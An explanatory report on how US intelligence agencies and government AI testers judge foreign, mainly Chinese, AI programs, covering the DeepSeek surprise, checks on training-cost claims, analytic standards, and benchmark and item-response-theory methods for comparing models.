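# How well intelligence agencies can judge foreign AI programs

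## What do analysts have to judge about a foreign AI program, and who does the judging?

Assessing a foreign AI program is part of scientific and technical intelligence, which covers other countries' science, technology and weapons. Analysts try to establish how capable another country's AI systems are, how fast they are improving and what its government wants from them. In the United States this work falls mainly to the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies and offices coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence. A few government bodies that test AI models but do no spying also contribute. The public record of this work is mostly American and mostly about China.

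The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says it aims to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. The public AI passage doesn't measure how good Chinese models are or how far they trail. By contrast, the agencies put the number of missiles that can threaten the American homeland at more than 3,000 now and expect more than 16,000 by 2035. Classified versions may well contain figures for AI too, but abilities are harder to count than missiles, partly because of how developers make AI models.

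### How a developer makes a frontier model, and what outsiders can see of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The first stage in making one is to assemble many thousands of advanced chips in a data centre with enough power to run them. This is the easiest stage to observe. Few companies make such chips, and sales leave traces in customs records and company accounts. A large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and electrical substation. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same data centre can train a frontier model or answer chatbot users' questions, and the two uses look alike from above.

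The developer also needs data, so it gathers text, code and images from the internet, buys more from specialist suppliers and generates some with other AI models. Outsiders see little of this, except when the developer uses distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Distillation takes a great many queries to the original model, and the company that runs that model has them in its logs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms also help to supply training data.

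During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts its data well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute. Analysts want this figure because it tracks the model's cost and, loosely, its ability. Apart from electricity use, a training run gives almost no outward sign, so outsiders have to estimate the compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, unless the developer publishes the figure or an insider reveals it. The finished model is a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has those files can run it.

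A developer tests its model before release and can publish as much or as little of the results as it likes. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The count covers only safety tests, so it doesn't show how often the companies publish capability scores, which are more useful for advertising.

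Analysts get the most evidence when a developer releases a model, though how much depends on the form of release. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight", and anyone can download and run them. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so outsiders can query the model but cannot inspect its internals. A developer can also keep a model for its own use or its government's, in which case outsiders may have nothing to examine.

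### The four questions

Officials who have to decide on export controls, defence budgets or the use of Chinese software want four answers:

1. What can the rival's best model do?
2. How far behind or ahead is it?
3. What is the rival building that it has not released?
4. What does the state intend to do with it?

Ability is the easiest of these to judge, at least for an open-weight model. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and American government testers could assess it without relying on the company's claims.

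Analysts usually express the distance between two countries as a capability gap, which is the number of months since the leading country first had a model as good as the other's current best. The Chinese company DeepSeek's releases of 2024–25 drew Washington's attention to this number. It is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on which tasks the testers choose and because today's gap is a poor guide to next year's. Distillation makes forecasting harder still, because the same test scores could fit two different situations. If the House committee is right about where Chinese progress comes from, Chinese developers may be able to follow closely but not lead, and cutting off their access to American models might widen the gap. If they would have found the same methods anyway, cutting them off would change little.

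A developer's public models set only a lower bound on what it can build. It may keep a stronger model on its own servers for months, and a military laboratory can adapt a public model without telling anyone. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that no such work exists. A secret model may also be harder to detect than a secret reactor, which needs fuel and cooling, because it may need only a share of a known data centre.

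Intent is even harder to judge, because the same act can have several motives. The House Homeland Security Committee found that China spreads open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers' work to industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy. Both accounts can be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. A state strategy might survive a bad year in the market, while a commercial tactic would probably end once it stopped making money. The committee also found that the effort has begun to earn money, which fits either account.

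### From a question to a judgment

An intelligence assessment begins with tasking, in which an official asks a question and managers turn it into a list of things for collectors to look for. *The Intelligence Edge*, an older brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides collection into four kinds, from human sources, signals, imagery and other geospatial data, and open sources. For an AI program, these might be an engineer who agrees to talk, an intercepted message about a failed training run, a photograph of a data centre and a technical paper in Chinese. All-source analysts, who use every kind of evidence, secret and public, then weigh these pieces against each other and write a judgment. Colleagues and other agencies review it before it goes to the official who asked.

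Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for the analysis. Congress required such standards in a 2004 law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons. The directive's first version dates from 2007 and its most recent approval from June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public website. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains a Senate bill that would write the directive into law.

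The directive's five main standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of tradecraft. Several of these rules bear directly on AI. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, including a source's age and motives, and a developer's own test scores can be both outdated and self-serving. They have to separate evidence from assumption, for instance when they have counted chips but only assumed what the chips were doing. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations, which matters most when judging intent. They should not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong.

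Words of probability have fixed meanings, in two interchangeable sets:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

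An analyst's confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. Suppose an analyst writes that a Chinese developer will "very likely" match the best current American model within six months. "Very likely" means a chance of 80 to 95 percent. Confidence describes how well supported that estimate is, and it can be low if the estimate rests on one engineer's account. To keep readers from confusing the two, analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

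Under the directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the amount and quality of the source material, and their "understanding of the topic". So an agency that knows little about machine learning ought to be less confident in its judgments about AI, however many secrets it has collected. The directive provides no way to check how well analysts understand a topic. Every analyst must take yearly training in the standards, but there is no matching requirement for knowledge of the subject.

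The public AI passage of March 2026 shows little of this apparatus. Its statements about China's rank and aims include neither a probability term nor a confidence level, although the pages on missiles often use "probably" and "almost certainly". However, the directive lets agencies fit the standards to each product's purpose, and readers wouldn't expect a short public summary to give the full reasoning.

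### Who does what

No single agency owns the subject. The main American bodies, and the British one that most resembles CAISI, divide the work roughly as follows.

| Body | Main job | What it can add on foreign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits human sources abroad; employs many all-source analysts | Informants in companies and ministries; broad judgments for the president |
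| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts communications and other signals | Messages between developers and officials; deep knowledge of software security |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Analyses foreign armed forces for the Pentagon | How a foreign military uses AI |
| Energy Department's intelligence office | Draws on the department's national laboratories | Scientists who know supercomputers and nuclear weapons |
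| National Intelligence Council | Coordinates judgments across the community | A joint estimate that records disagreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models for the Commerce Department | Measurements of foreign models it can run |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests advanced AI for the British government | Independent measurements from an ally |

The NSA recently began testing AI models as well as collecting intelligence. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director sets a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that scores models on their skill in cyber operations, and decides which models cross the threshold. Developers who take part in the scheme then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)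 objects to this design because when one office both writes and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer, but an agency that has measured the best American models at least has a baseline for comparing a Chinese one.

CAISI's formal mandate comes closest to the four questions. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include assessing the abilities of American and adversary systems, judging the state of international competition and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The long name is new. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",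 a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. CAISI's evaluations of security risks are unclassified, and it coordinates with the intelligence community but isn't part of it.

CAISI's resources are small for its mandate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from early November, describes a tiny office with no permanent leader, whose staff report to the White House and which has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) put a CAISI draft out for public comment about two weeks later. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

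Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became the administration's "AI czar" in October 2026, charged with coordinating efforts to keep the United States in the lead. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton also heads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. He therefore oversees judgments about foreign AI and coordinates the policy that they inform. This need not distort any assessment, but it makes Directive 203's rule on political independence more important, because an analyst who thinks that officials overstate the Chinese threat, or the American lead, works in a community whose head has a stake in the answer.

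### Why AI is unlike a missile or a reactor

States run missile and nuclear programs, which leave physical evidence. Radar picks up flight tests, photographs show silos, and reactors give off heat and consume fuel that inspectors can trace. Intelligence agencies spent decades building systems to collect this kind of evidence.

Private firms lead AI development, so company engineers, at home and abroad, have much of the knowledge an analyst needs. A government can't simply order its own weapons designers to interpret the evidence. Civilian and military work are also hard to separate, because an army can turn a commercial model into a military tool with new instructions or a little extra training, without building a factory.

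Because an AI model is software, it can be copied across a border in an afternoon without being detected by satellite. But testers can also download an open-weight model and run it a thousand times in a laboratory, which no Cold War analyst could do with a Soviet missile. Analysts therefore have a great deal of evidence about what a rival chooses to publish and little about everything else.

The pace of AI development is another difficulty. CSIS observed that intelligence agencies tend to take years to buy technology, while commercial innovation makes it outdated in months. Assessments go out of date just as quickly. The 2026 threat assessment used information available up to 14 March, and GLM-5.2 came out three months later. The agencies write classified papers between these assessments, but a yearly public judgment on AI is bound to describe models that their makers have already replaced.

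### Technical capacity

Technical capacity, the ability to make these judgments well, has four parts. It requires people who understand machine learning well enough to read a developer's paper and notice when a claim is implausible. They need access to the evidence, both secret reporting and what companies know. They need the means to test a model, including a copy of its weights, chips, and time. They also need enough standing for decision-makers to listen to them.

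Strength in one part of the assessment does not make up for weakness in another. For example, outside experts cannot see intercepted messages if they lack a security clearance (official permission to receive classified information), and analysts who have a clearance still cannot run the model without chips.

Standing is the easiest part to overlook. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and years later Congress had to pay to remove it.

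## Were the agencies caught out by DeepSeek?

The 2012 warning about Huawei is public, and so is the carriers' response. Officials, senators and executives have said that DeepSeek's models surprised them in January 2025, but whatever the intelligence agencies told them beforehand is still classified. Even so, a good deal of evidence about DeepSeek was already public by then, and it makes some explanations for the surprise more likely than others.

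### From hedge fund to front page

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. High-Flyer funded the new company itself because outside investors saw no business model.

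Chinese media published glowing profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article. The profiles described the company's large new office and its aim of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. DeepSeek is also based in Hangzhou, which offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. These were weak warnings by themselves, since China has many ambitious start-ups. A better clue was that DeepSeek was one of the few Chinese companies with a cluster of A100 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story from September 2025.

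By 2024 there were technical clues too. In May DeepSeek released its V2 model, which used a new method to cut one of the main uses of memory in answering a query by about 93 percent. Patel and colleagues write that many leading American labs took note. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as that autumn.

Senior officials had also heard an estimate of how long America's lead would last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such a model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Before the release, the company briefed officials at the National Security Council, the Energy Department and elsewhere. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a conference in June 2025. As The Washington Times (2025) reported, OpenAI told the officials that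 it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later. So the estimate was about right. What OpenAI got wrong was who would catch up, because it had not expected the first to be a Chinese lab. (Google might dispute "first": Patel and colleagues point out that it had released a reasoning model of its own a month before DeepSeek did.)

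DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, with a detailed account of how it had trained the model. By the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best-known American models at the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states in its introduction that DeepSeek had distilled reasoning ability into V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". A careful reader could therefore have known, weeks before the panic, that the company already had a reasoning model called R1.

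DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Its free app quickly became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. The following Monday Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, a record one-day loss of $600 billion according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*. Trump called the news a "wake-up call", the National Security Council began a review, and the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's products at all. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called the episode "an export control failure" in a letter reported in The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025).

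Nobody in this debate seems to have had an official measurement of the models. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" John Cornyn, a Republican senator, repeated a suggestion that China might be lying. Bloomberg Government published both remarks on 29 January in *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). By then, anyone with enough chips had been able to download and run V3 for a month. Tim Fist told a House subcommittee that Washington's first reaction was based only on DeepSeek's account of its own abilities (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). That is a fair inference from officials' public statements, but those statements can't rule out a classified test.

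### What the $5.6 million covered

Much of the alarm came from the claim that DeepSeek had built V3 for less than $6 million, when American companies were spending billions. The V3 technical report shows how DeepSeek reached that figure. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
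| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so nobody paid this bill as such.

An analyst would first check whether the figures are consistent. DeepSeek reports that its cluster of 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days to process a trillion tokens. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 55 days, or 2.7 million GPU-hours, which matches the table.

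The next check is whether the chips could have done the work in that time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights): two to make a prediction and four to adjust the model afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The training compute was therefore about

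6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* made this calculation and compared the result with the chips' theoretical maximum speed. DeepSeek would have needed to reach about 23 percent of that speed, which is unremarkable. A figure of 90 percent would have been good reason to suspect that the company was hiding chips. Epoch AI found the reported cost, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) later applied general formulas for training compute and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's count.

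The number of training tokens is the one input outsiders can't verify. Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they can inspect the model's size but not how much data it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used far more data than it reported, the real cost would be higher. But the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of this size. An analyst could defend calling the GPU-hour count "very likely" accurate, in the vocabulary of Directive 203.

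People misunderstood what the number covered. In its report, DeepSeek states directly after the total that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and any abandoned attempts at earlier designs. If DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as Patel and colleagues believe, the figure also omits some of OpenAI's costs.

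Estimates of the company's total spending are far higher. Patel and colleagues put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure, and the cost of running them at $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, a stronger model that Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The other 30,000 or so would have to be H20s, which are less efficient for training, so the total overstates what DeepSeek had for building new models.

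Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, valued 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He took the chip count from press reports and credits the breakdown to SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' estimate, so an analyst who treated the two estimates as independent would be counting one source twice. Directive 203 would also require the analyst to mention that Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls.

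A fairer comparison is between single training runs. Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so V3 was several times cheaper, perhaps ten times. He also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out well after Sonnet and was somewhat weaker, so he calculates that an eighth of Sonnet's training cost would have been in line with the trend.

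DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when it reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million from the published method. If DeepSeek's figure is right, a competent outside estimate was more than three times too high. CTV News reports 80 hours of training on the 512 chips, which would cost only about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The rest of the $294,000 presumably paid for other stages, such as training R1-Zero, the experimental version that came before R1.

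The company also admitted for the first time that it owned A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work. Whether it had H100s is still in dispute. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, obtained after the export ban, while Nvidia maintained that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Secret reporting could add a lot here, because DeepSeek has an obvious reason not to publish the answer.

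### Four explanations for the surprise

Secret collection may have failed. Analysts may have lacked the skill to understand public papers, or the subject may have been too low a priority for anyone to look hard. The agencies may also have warned officials, who took no notice. More than one of these could be true.

The evidence that intelligence collection failed is weak. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, told The Cipher Brief soon after R1's release that he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not seen a breakthrough coming. He had not seen the current intelligence and was judging by how markets and officials reacted. Warner's testimony is stronger evidence, because the intelligence committee sees classified work. Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) quotes him as saying that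 the intelligence community was "caught off guard". He did not say whether informants and intercepts had produced nothing useful or analysts had overlooked information they already had. An informant might have supplied R1's test scores early, or a list of DeepSeek's chips. But nobody needed an informant to learn that the company was close to the frontier, because the V3 report showed that in December.

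Fist blames a lack of technical capability inside government, because Washington was unprepared even though DeepSeek had published its research and people knew that it relied on American chips. The hint about R1 supports this view, as do the months of SemiAnalysis coverage of DeepSeek. But Fist, too, is inferring the cause from the surprise itself, and no agency has released what its analysts read or wrote in 2024. Even an agency with many machine-learning experts would have missed DeepSeek if none of them had been assigned to watch Chinese start-ups.

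There is more direct testimony that the subject had low priority. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. The newspaper was paraphrasing him, and he was contrasting the past with the cultural change that the agency's new leaders wanted, so the admission was less painful than it sounds. Warner, from the other party, largely agrees. Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025) reports his view that the agencies concentrate too much on foreign governments and militaries, and that they seriously expanded spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the previous two or three years. Counting back from December 2025, the expansion began around the time DeepSeek was founded. New sources take time to recruit, so the expanded effort might well have had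 little to report by the end of 2024.

The agencies may have given a warning that nobody heeded. Parts of the government knew of DeepSeek, since Pentagon employees tried the chatbot in autumn 2024, and the officials whom OpenAI briefed had reason to expect a rival model around the turn of the year. The Cipher Brief's opinion article concludes that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research, because senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations were surprised. That doesn't quite follow, because officials who ignored a warning would also have been surprised. A paper circulated in December would also have come at a bad time, when one set of officials was leaving and the other had not yet started. But no one has produced such a paper or claimed to have written one.

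Low priority is the best supported of the four explanations, since a serving official and a senator who oversees the agencies both describe it. It would also partly explain the others, because an agency that gives commercial AI low priority will recruit few sources in Chinese companies and hire few people who can read their papers. The public evidence makes a lack of skill plausible. The evidence for or against the other two explanations is almost entirely in files that remain closed.

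### The case against calling it a failure

China still trailed the United States after the release of V3 and R1. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Fist gives a gap of about eight months, but this estimate is not fully independent, because Fist cites Amodei's essay for the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI made its own comparison and estimated around six months. The gap was shorter for reasoning. R1 came out only about four months after o1, although OpenAI had by then shown results from o3, a much stronger successor. Reasoning was also unusually easy to copy at the time, because the technique was so new that a company with a good base model could make large gains with a small amount of extra training.

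An agency could also say in its defence that the people who build these systems were surprised too. OpenAI had all the technical skills that the agencies are said to lack, and it still didn't expect a Chinese company to be first. This is a reasonable defence on the technical question but a weaker one on who would catch up, because the agencies have a duty to keep track of Chinese companies and OpenAI doesn't. The agencies may also have had less to go on than it seems in hindsight. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* records that three other Chinese labs announced models at about the same time and claimed they could match o1, so even an analyst who expected a Chinese reasoning model that winter might have picked the wrong company. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the announcements, but the companies could instead have been hurrying to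 publish before the Lunar New Year holiday.

Whether the agencies failed depends partly on what officials had asked them to do. If officials had told them to watch China's commercial labs, the agencies should have known about DeepSeek and been able to explain its $5.6 million training cost within days. If nobody had asked, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the priorities. Both the officials' requests and the agencies' reports are secret. On the public evidence, Washington was not badly wrong about how long the American lead would last, but it was unprepared for a Chinese company to be the one that narrowed it, and it had no trusted expert to explain what the $5.6 million included and left out.

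### The Huawei phone of 2023

This had happened before, in 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone whose main chip came from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process, which American policymakers had not realised China could manage under export controls. (The number is a label for the generation of manufacturing, and smaller means more advanced.) Huawei launched the phone while the US commerce secretary was visiting Beijing. Fist calls the episode a "blind spot" and compares it with DeepSeek, as does Usher. Warner was still complaining in December 2025 that "we got caught off guard" by an SMIC chip, though Warner called it a six-nanometre one and may have meant a later product.

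In both cases a commercial company did something that export controls were supposed to make difficult, and Washington found out when the product went on sale. DeepSeek had published its methods and weights beforehand, whereas SMIC made its progress inside a factory, and outsiders could examine its chip only once they could buy the phone. Better readers of technical papers might have given warning of R1, but an informant or an intercepted message would have been more useful in SMIC's case. Of the four explanations, low priority fits both surprises most easily.

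## How can a government measure a foreign model it can run?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, seven days after its release. Both describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge how far to trust the results.

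### From download to score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. Paying Z.ai for access to the copy on its own servers would have been easier, but Z.ai would then have received every question, including the unpublished ones, and could have changed the model without telling anyone.

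CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at lower precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. A model can also do badly because the tester has set it up wrongly. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics. To avoid setup errors, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. The results matched, which suggests that CAISI's copy was working properly.

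The next decision is which benchmarks to use. Anyone can repeat a public benchmark, but its questions and answers may be in the model's training data, in which case a good score could partly reflect memory. Testers call this contamination. An unpublished benchmark largely avoids contamination, but outsiders can't check it.

Some benchmarks consist of questions. Others set a job, such as repairing a program, and the model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and trying again. An agent with unlimited time might succeed eventually by brute persistence, so CAISI gives every model the same budget, counted in weighted tokens:

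weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually by far the largest of the three counts, because an agent rereads its own history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 distinct tokens and takes in 10 million in total, including repeats. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 tokens. That is just over the 500,000-token limit on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but only about half the limit on CAISI's hardest programming test. Finally, the testers score the results, mostly by checking whether an answer is right or a repaired program runs correctly.

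### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
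| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (bug repair) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience (expert-level problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
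| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All domains | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI judged it about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

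Both results could have been reported honestly. V4 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and is no more than a point behind on the fifth. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included. Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore depends on whether those three tests are counted.

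Contamination may explain part of the pattern, since PortBench is unpublished and few people outside the ARC Prize Foundation have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. But the hacking puzzles come from a public training platform, and V4 did badly on those too. DeepSeek might have trained V4 hardest on the skills that well-known benchmarks test, or chosen to report tests on which it did well. GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 solved 42 percent of PortBench, against 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

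CAISI's evaluation also has two weaknesses. CAISI checked its copy of V4 by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. That check would not have revealed a fault that affected only long agent tasks, and two of V4's three poor results came from agent tasks. V4's 32 percent score on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and inferred the remaining results statistically.

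### How nine results become one score

The combined score comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is 50 percent. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e to the power θ − δ, so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

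Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimated them by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including the nine in the table. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Among the nine, ARC-AGI-2 is alone in its domain, so it counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

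CAISI then converts ability into points, with 200 points for a threefold change in the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, which is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12.5. Take a task that GPT-5.5 has an 80 percent chance of solving. Its odds are 4 to 1. V4's odds are 4 / 12.5 = 0.32 to 1, which is a chance of 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24 percent. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as tenfold per 400 points, which is slightly steeper and gives a 14-fold difference and 22 percent.)

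The benchmark scores in the table suggest a much smaller gap. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times V4's. The 12.5-fold ratio applies to a single task, whereas a benchmark includes some tasks that both models find easy and others that both rarely solve. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds on three tasks are 100 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1 to 10, and are 12.5 times V4's on each. GPT-5.5 then solves 63 percent of them on average and V4 solves 38 percent, and the odds calculated from those averages differ less than threefold.

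Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, says that in this simple version of the theory a model's total score carries all the information about its ability, and it lists multidimensional abilities among the caveats. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at hacking can therefore get the same θ as one with the opposite profile. V4 is a fairly strong example of such unevenness, so an official worried about cyberattacks should look at the cyber row before the combined score.

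### Kimi K3, a week after release

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the testers had no weights to download. They report that K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets the flawed software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attacks are scored by milestones, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. K3 reached 32.2 percent of the milestones, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the best American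 models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the highest milestone, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

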